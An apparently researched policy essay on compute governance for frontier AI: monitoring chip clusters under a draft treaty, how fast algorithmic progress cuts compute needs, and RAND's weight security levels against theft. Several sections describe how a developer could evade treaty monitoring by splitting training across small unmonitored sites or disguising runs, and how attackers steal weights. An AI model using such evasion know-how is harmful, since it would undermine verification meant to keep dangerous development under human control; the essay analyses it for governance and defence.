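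The next step is to gather the chips into monitored data centres. This would apply to any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is sensible for today's methods because, at the speed *nanochat* gets from an H100, 16 of them would need nearly six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, although lower-precision arithmetic could cut that to two or three. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about three weeks. The owner of a cluster within the limit could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without asking for it, and there would be no monitored data centre for inspectors to visit.

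The 16-chip limit would not stop anyone who had a short general algorithm either. At Byrnes's upper limit for the brain's computing speed, twenty years of learning takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which a permitted cluster could perform in about four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of AI would probably need far less compute, and that their agreement would not be robust if somebody got one to work. This is one reason they also want to restrict research.

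Barnett expects locating the chips that people already own to be considerably harder than tracking new ones. Intelligence agencies and police would have to combine sales records, electricity use, owners' declarations, inspections and tips from insiders. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, which makes the search easier. But Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. Ten thousand smuggled chips could train the same model whether they were a tenth or a thousandth of the world's supply. Armed forces may also refuse to let rivals inspect their computers.

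New chips are easier to track from the factory to a monitored site because few factories make them. Export controls on chipmaking machines would help keep the number of factories small.

Finally, inspectors have to make sure the chips in monitored data centres do only permitted work. That mostly means telling training apart from inference, which would remain legal. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

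The technology for doing this remotely is not ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms proposed in policy papers and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Researchers have trained classifiers that use signs such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other computing work. These were 95% accurate in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested them on training runs disguised as other work. Barnett also warns that later methods may blur the line between training and inference.

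A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would be more reliable. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and people can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari thinks chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that, so a government that wants the option of using these meters has to pay for the research well before it needs them.

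If states didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, which would be easy. But everyone would then lose the use of existing models, and being able to use them is the main thing that makes the regime bearable.

### Thousands of chips to train a model, thirteen to run it

All of this works only as long as the thing to control is training, which by Barnett's figures takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for a frontier model. How few chips can run the finished model depends mainly on memory, because they have to hold all the weights at once to run it at a useful speed. A 1 TB weight file is 1,000 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory:

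1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

In practice the owner would want a few more chips, since the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Compressing the weights from one byte each to half a byte would let seven chips hold the file, though the model might become less accurate.

Even without compression, the model would fit on a cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, since sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which leaves 280 GB to spare. This supports Barnett's claim that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster.

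Chips still limit how much someone can do with stolen weights. A thief with 13 GPUs could run one copy of the model, while a developer with 10,000 could run about 770 at once and one with 100,000 about 7,700. A company that wanted to sell the model to millions of people would need a large data centre, which inspectors could find. But Sastry and colleagues point out that some harms don't depend on the number of copies. If one copy helped somebody design a new pathogen, the design could spread without the model.

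So the hardware that a government has to control depends on what has already spread:

| What has spread | Hardware to control | Smallest cluster that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dangerous weights nor a more efficient algorithm | Clusters that can train a frontier model, and smaller ones that somebody could link together | Thousands of data-centre chips, if nobody links small clusters |
| The weights | All training clusters, plus everything with enough memory to run the model | About 13 chips of 80 GB for a 1 TB file |
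| The algorithm | Everything that could complete a training run with it in a reasonable time | About 20 H100s for a run of 100 days at Byrnes's limit for the brain, or a gaming PC in the extreme case |
| Both | Everything that could either run the weights or train with the algorithm | Whichever is smaller, and training may become cheaper because it can start from the existing weights |

The table can also be used to compare a leaked algorithm with a leaked weight file. A leak of the weights reduces the smallest cluster that matters from 10,000 chips to 13. To have the same effect, a leaked algorithm would have to cut training compute by a factor of about 770, or about 7,700 starting from 100,000 chips, if the run took the same time as before. No single technique that laboratories are known to have saves nearly that much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, one of the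 most important inventions in the field, cut training compute by a factor of about seven.

Byrnes expects brain-like learning to use 1,000 times less compute than the language models of 2022. If he is right, losing the algorithm would be about as bad for compute control as losing the weights, and possibly worse, since anyone who had it could train as many different models as they liked. If a laboratory's best secret saves only a factor of three, the smallest training cluster would still need more than 3,000 chips after the secret was lost, and inspectors could find a cluster of that size. People who disagree about what to restrict are often making different guesses about how much compute the algorithm saves. Smaller savings also add up, so a regime would have to lower its thresholds over time even if it never lost any weights.

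Barnett concludes that never training a catastrophically dangerous model would cost far less than containing one. Once such a model exists, states also have to monitor inference, even if the developer hasn't shared the model, because no one yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

### Splitting a training run between small sites

The plan depends on large training runs needing large clusters. Developers put their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model separately for a number of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. Because they communicate less often and compress what they send, an ordinary internet connection may be fast enough.

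Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a well-funded developer who uses distributed training to avoid detection under the draft treaty's rules. Rahman works at the same institute as Barnett. In the simulation, no site has more computing capacity than about 16 H100s, and the connections run at 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than those in a data centre. The developer has about two years.

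| Size of run | Rule that applies above this size | Small sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | Well-planned run in one data centre that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty: banned | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: safety evaluations | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

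The result means that two permitted clusters would be enough to break the draft treaty's central rule. It is less alarming for frontier models, because the developer who spends $3.8 billion gets a model about as good as one from a run the size of GPT-4's. Copies that train separately diverge, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Each site also has little memory, so the developer has to train a model much too small for the compute used. Rahman thinks the figures in the last column are too pessimistic where the mismatch is modest, because developers often choose a smaller model to make it cheaper to run.

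The estimate for the small run is also more certain. The largest model actually trained this way, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty's limit. Rahman took the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion weights, so the estimate for 10^26 FLOP extrapolates far beyond them. It also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text.

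Two years is a long time for a training run. Rahman calculates that, at the current pace of progress, a run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods could start later and finish with a better model. A treaty that slowed progress would remove this reason to keep runs short, so a secret project could train for longer. But a longer run would also give people more chances to report it.

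Distributed training makes a project harder to detect, but the developer still has to get the chips, and needs more of them than it would at a single site. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much when it is split across sites. He thinks monitoring internet traffic is unpromising because the sites need to send so little data. He has more confidence in registering chips, checking their locations, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspected sites at short notice. An operation with thousands of sites needs a lot of staff, any of whom could report it. These measures work better against companies than against states, which can stop their staff from talking and refuse inspections.

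He also wants the treaty to limit the memory of unregistered clusters to 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips combine modest speed with a lot of memory, which makes them attractive for secret training. He estimates that the limit would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50%. It would not stop people from running stolen weights, though, because a 1 TB model fits into 1,280 GB. To prevent that, the limit would have to be below 1,000 GB, and lower still if they could compress the model.

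### Compute as a measure of danger

A limit on training compute is useful only if more compute means more danger. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that US policy has taken this link for granted and that it often doesn't hold for weapons. The Ukrainian military uses models with a few million weights, about a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models. They run on small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of one of Nvidia's high-end data-centre chips. A dataset of Chinese origin is used to train systems that find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Any compute threshold low enough to cover either of these examples would also restrict ordinary computing.

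Gupta and Reddie also point to DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, two strong Chinese models trained on chips that complied with US export controls. This example is weaker evidence against Barnett's regime. The export controls limited the performance of the chips that companies could sell to China, and DeepSeek was able to train R1 with the chips it could get. A limit on total operations would have applied whatever chips DeepSeek used, and training R1 took about four times as many operations as the draft treaty allows.

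Sastry and colleagues had already conceded much of the point about small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, over a hundred times less than GPT-4. A similar model that helped design pathogens would be far below any general threshold. The US executive order of 2023 dealt with this by lowering the reporting threshold to 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues think that compute controls suit risks from a small number of very large general models, and that governments need other policies for other risks.

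Even for general models, the amount of training becomes a less reliable measure of ability as methods improve. Training the best model takes more compute each year, but reaching any fixed level of ability takes less. A government that controls large clusters can therefore keep control over the leading developers while losing it over everyone a few years behind. This is enough only if the leading developers can use their better models to protect everyone else, and Byrnes doubts they can.

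Gupta and Reddie also have a political objection. Governments never agreed on what harm the thresholds were meant to prevent, so they can easily bargain the thresholds away. Even if chips may be easy to withhold, controls on them depend on a government's willingness to keep them in place. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that limited exports of both advanced chips and the weights of advanced models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its high-end H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

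They would rather define the harm first and then test what AI systems can do, using benchmarks that evaluators keep up to date. Such tests would measure danger more directly than compute does, but evaluators can only test a model that already exists. That may be early enough for a drone's targeting system. Barnett, however, worries about models that nobody could reliably contain after training, and a regulator needs a way to assess those before the training run starts. Planned compute is a crude guide, but it is available at that point. A regulator could use it to decide which projects to examine and then judge them by tests, except where the danger is so great that the tests would come too late.

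### Capability added when the model runs

Training compute has also become a less complete measure because developers can improve a model's answers by letting it run longer on each problem, as today's "reasoning" models do, or by running many copies and picking the best answer. Rahman notes that, within limits, this extra compute can have the same effect as extra training compute. A developer could stop training just below a threshold and make up some of the difference by using more compute each time someone runs the model.

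The draft treaty permits inference on existing models, so it doesn't limit how long they run. Scher and colleagues call reasoning models an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs. They think the treaty would probably still be sufficient if states adopted it soon. If running a permitted model for longer could make it dangerous, states would have to monitor inference too, which would be more intrusive.

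The number of chips the regime would have to monitor depends on whether the extra ability comes from running many copies of a model at once or running one copy for longer. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which the regime would monitor anyway. A task that needed 1,000 copies of a 1 TB model working at the same time would take 13,000 chips, as many as some frontier training runs. But if one copy could do the same task in a few months, 13 chips would be enough.

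## How much compute a better algorithm saves

Developers need less compute every year to train a model of a given ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a government that controls large clusters can, for most of a decade, prevent anyone with a small cluster from training a model as powerful as today's best. If it falls sixtyfold a year, those controls work for about two years. Researchers have published both rates, which differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Recent experiments suggest that people with small budgets may gain less from new methods than either rate implies.

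### How researchers measure the saving

Suppose one training method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a newer one needs 10^23. The newer method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. This gain is hard to measure directly because few people train a large model with an outdated method, so researchers mostly infer it from models that also differ in size, training data and date.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights N and the amount of text D it trains on:

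L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so lowering the loss by increasing N or D takes more compute. The study assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a constant percentage every year, and estimated the percentages that best fitted the models. It found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 3 a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of about 1.8 to 5 a year.

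This figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out everything developers do afterwards, including the training that produces reasoning models. Anson Ho has since criticised his own study, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), for wrongly treating all laboratories as having equally good methods at any one time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that progress could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated once this is corrected.

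### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

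The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fall of about 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives about 20x. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also worked on the draft treaty. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten benchmarks. Within each group, he fitted a line through the models that used less compute than any earlier model in the group. On the median line, compute fell 16x a year. A weighted average of the lines gave 57x, which he rounds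 to 60x.

Some of the lines are based on very few models. One has only two points and falls by about 2x a year, while another falls by 30,000x. A reader of Scher's full post objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got 16x and 44x. The reader withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. Their forecasts were still similar. The reader predicted a fall of about 13x over the following year for one score, while Scher's general expectation was 20x, with an 80% chance of between 2x and 200x.

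*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates between 3x and 4x. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is inferred from the falling prices of open models. Ho's own best guess for all stages of training is now 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He says this guess might change from one day to the next.

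Scher's question is the most relevant one for anyone worried about existing capabilities spreading. But catching up is easier than going first, because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of the model that already has it. A rate that depends on someone else having trained a larger model might not continue if governments stopped developers from training larger models.

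### Eight chips against a run of 5 × 10^26 operations

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that. Eight of them running for a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, supply:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

Compare this with a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times as much as GPT-4 took. The larger run uses 5,000 times more compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes after t years, where r^t = 5,000, so:

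t = log 5,000 / log r

| Fall in required compute per year | Source of the rate | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough (eight H100s for a year) | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough (the draft treaty's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 2.1 | 1.5 |

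These times are how long the owner of the eight chips would wait before starting, and the model would be ready a year after that. Chips also get cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, someone who spent the same amount on newer chips would wait 6.3 years instead of 7.8 at the slowest rate.

This calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, and that the owner of the small cluster learns about each improvement, has the skill to use it, and has suitable data. It also assumes that a model can be made small enough to train in the memory of eight chips without losing the ability in question. It treats equal benchmark scores as equal capability, although a small model tuned to the tests may be worse at other work. By the time anyone with a small cluster matched the model from today's large run, the leading laboratories would have more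 capable models.

The most doubtful assumption is that a saving found at large scale is just as big at small scale.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho and colleagues' 2024 work implies that better methods cut the compute needed for pre-training by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced this saving. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the main network design for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly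 overlap.

Adding published estimates for techniques they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, would cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together with smaller improvements, these two changes would reduce compute by a factor of 3,360, and they account for 88% of that reduction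 on a logarithmic scale.

So some of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was developers moving to larger runs, where existing inventions saved more compute. The measured rate of progress can also depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency gain of these models over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

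This matters for the owner of eight H100s, whose budget stays the same. A factor of 76 over eleven years is only about 1.5x a year, and at that rate a 5,000-fold gap would take about 21 years to close. But the factor of 76 comes from tiny runs, and a cluster that can supply 10^23 FLOP exceeds even the 2023 compute level to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their results. Its owner would probably benefit more from new methods than the experiments suggest, though less than the largest laboratories would.

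The extrapolation is also very long. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2. Ho describes an earlier version of the work as extrapolating "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. The paper acknowledges that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap with the transformer.

If the result holds, it raises the value of a major algorithmic secret. The factor of seven that Scher and colleagues cited for the transformer is close to what it saves in small runs. Stolen weights cut the number of chips somebody needs by a factor of about 770, and a secret that cut compute by a factor of 352 would come within about a factor of two of that. Such a secret would still be exceptional, since most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than a factor of two.

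*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of scale dependence. Researchers usually treat capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithm and T is training compute. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 100 to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten under the usual formula but leaves it unchanged under this one. The better algorithm doesn't help until its owner has more compute. If this formula is right, leaking the algorithm would do little for anyone without a large cluster.

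The paper also raises another possible explanation. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because their employers were planning large runs. If so, a cap on compute would encourage them to look for methods that work on small runs, and past experience would be a poor guide to how much progress they could make.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Ho points out that if efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which seems far too much for two designs that have so much in common. He thinks better data explains a lot of the difference, and says Beren Millidge makes the best case for this.

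Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with the later Chinese model Qwen3. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which other models generated to teach the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 is much better than Qwen3 at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures this.

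Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using one public model recipe and one public collection of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced it by a factor of 12. Changing both gave an improvement of 1.57x a year, close to the 1.5x implied by Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total.

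Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a quarter of the compute *nanochat* needs to train its $100 chatbot. They warn that filtering training data may help small models more, because small models have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. They also think many new model designs mattered most because they let developers train models at sizes where older designs broke down, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving in a small experiment.

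If data accounts for most of the saving, then "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it, and it is also misleading to think of the saving as a secret short enough to memorise. A training dataset can be far larger than a weight file. The method for making the dataset may be short, such as a rule for filtering web pages, but somebody still has to collect the pages or pay for the synthetic text.

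Some of that text comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so the result looks like a large gain in efficiency. But the smaller model's developer also needed access to the larger model, which an algorithm alone would not have provided.

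### Inventing new methods under a cap

A cap on compute might also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total operations and the hardware that its inventors reported using in the original paper.

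He also estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers could never have used more than eight H100s' worth of hardware. The same share would have been possible if they could never have used more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The transformer needed only eight P100s, a much older chip. All the experiments in its paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about the same as *nanochat*. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

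The estimates leave out failed experiments, which could have used far more compute than the published ones. They also leave out later work to check that a method holds up at scale, and any unpublished work from closed laboratories. Most of these omissions make inventing an algorithm appear to take less compute than it did. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully and could run their hardware for longer. Barnett concludes that a cap alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically.

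Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about limits on compute, because researchers who can't run large experiments may never notice an important method that looks unimpressive in small ones. The transformer doesn't fit either view neatly. It accounts for most of the saving that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and its inventors developed it on a single machine, but much of its value became clear only when other people used it to train far larger models. Under a cap, researchers might therefore still come up with many new methods but be unable to tell which ones are valuable.

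The compute needed to develop a new algorithm is also growing. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, it grew by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels could slow progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what frontier training used in 2025.

### What laboratories' secrets have been worth

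In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting algorithms before weights. He argued that a country that stole GPT-4's weights would gain little of lasting value, since much better models were coming. Laboratories were already working out how to build those models, so he thought their algorithmic secrets needed the highest level of protection years before the weights did. He expected the secrets to be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more compute, and predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

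Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve about 3.2x a year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage takes four. His estimate therefore depends on both how fast laboratories improve their methods and how long they can keep their lead. At Ho's rate of 10x a year, a one-year lead would give a tenfold advantage.

Reasoning models are the best evidence that Aschenbrenner was about right on how much compute a secret algorithm can save. Ho cites an estimate that the early ones were worth roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests. OpenAI released the first, o1, without publishing its training method, but DeepSeek came close to matching it within months, using less training compute. If a secret is worth ten times more compute but lasts only a few months, it needs protection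 early, as Aschenbrenner said, but it doesn't give its owner the several-year lead he expected.

The leading laboratories have also stayed close to one another. In late 2025 the top ten models in the *Rosetta Stone* study were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier moved 0.55 units a year, a difference of about four months. None of the laboratories had a secret that put it years ahead of the others, though they could all have had valuable secrets of about equal worth.

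*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for advantages from companies' private methods in 809 models released up to March 2025. It compares the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, allowing for training compute and release date, and attributes the consistent differences between companies to their private methods. For the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that everyone shared improved by a factor of 7.5.

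Private methods mattered more for smaller models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the typical small developer, probably because of its Phi models, small networks that learn largely from synthetic text. DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Even within a company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others. The comparison also counts good engineering, specialised training and access to a stronger model as a teacher, so not all of the advantage is secret knowledge that a thief could copy.

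Using a training recipe can cost far less than building the organisation that produced it. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, around 90 times as much. That hardware also served customers and trained other models, so the total overstates the cost of discovering the recipe, but it is a better guide than $5.6 million to what a company needs to compete with the leaders.

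Someone who stole the complete recipe and the data could in principle skip the research and pay only for the final run. They would still need about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is two months on 2,000 chips or 20 years on 16. Much of the recipe was already public. DeepSeek had invented five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for the model, and the true share is probably lower, because developers tend to cite their own work.

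It is hard to say whether Aschenbrenner's prediction about leaks came true, because outsiders may not be able to tell how a rival caught up. The rival might have stolen a method, worked it out independently, read about it, or trained on the leader's outputs.

### Why leaders benefit too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of algorithmic progress. The access effect lets more people afford a model of a given ability. The performance effect lets anyone get a better model for the same money. As a result, the actor with the most compute usually reaches a new capability first and has a better model by the time others can afford that capability.

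Suppose a leader trains with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^24. If a new method makes both of them ten times more efficient, the follower gets a model that would previously have taken 10^25 FLOP, and the leader gets one that would have taken 5 × 10^27. The leader still has 500 times as much effective compute. If the method works better at large scale, the leader's advantage grows.

The follower will still reach the leader's present level eventually. At a steady 3x a year, that takes 5.7 years, which gives the leader and the government time to learn what the model can do and prepare for others to have it. At 60x a year, they have about 18 months. Secrecy can lengthen the delay if it keeps followers from using the leader's improvements. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models this catch-up and argues that private innovations could slow it considerably. Smaller developers would still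 catch up in the long run, as long as shared methods keep improving at all.

If a treaty held everyone to the same compute limit, no leader would have a much larger model with which to discover a danger first or help defend against it. Each new method would let everyone train a more capable model within the limit at the same time.

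## Keeping weights from being stolen

A lead in compute keeps a developer ahead only while others have to train their own models. Someone who steals the developer's weights catches up as soon as they have the file. It helps the developer that the file is very large and that hardly anyone needs a copy.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) explains why it studied weights before any other asset. One reason is that a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and pays only to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). Weights are also easier to confine than a model's design, which many engineers have to know and any of them could remember. Copying a trillion weights by hand, at one per second, would take about 32,000 years.

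Most people who work with a model never need to see its weights, because they only send it text and read the answer. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few servers, behind a program that lets text through in both directions and blocks everything else.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 methods of attack, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each one. It then described a level of protection to match each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later called these levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5) to distinguish them from their own levels for algorithmic insights.

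| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| WSL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
| WSL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
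| WSL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| WSL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; strict limits on suppliers; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. WSL2 mostly means doing ordinary security thoroughly. At WSL3, the developer must assume an attacker is already inside, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At WSL4, the developer stops trusting software at the critical points and builds the restrictions into hardware.

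Confidential computing, for example, keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip that uses them. The chip then prevents the computer it is plugged into from accessing them, even if a hacker controls that computer. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for commercial use.

Extra security in one place doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Excellent encryption is little help if someone can bribe an administrator who is allowed to export the weights. Some attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

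The experts largely agreed about WSL1 and WSL2, but they disagreed about how to stop states. Some thought the WSL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper half of the table therefore depends much more on judgement than the lower half, which is close to settled practice.

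### What WSL5 would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach WSL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He thinks the United States is still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and proposes a national programme lasting two to three years.

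That is a lot of money, but American operators of AI data centres plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. IAPS warns that the new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It is cheaper to include security features from the start, and some can't be added later.

The most detailed plan is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), members of a non-profit task force. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach WSL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is meant to protect against an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

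In this design, a laboratory develops AI on a network with no outside connections. The most sensitive weights on that network stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. The computers in an enclave run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. No network cable connects one enclave directly to another, and anything too large for the permitted data rate has to travel on encrypted drives.

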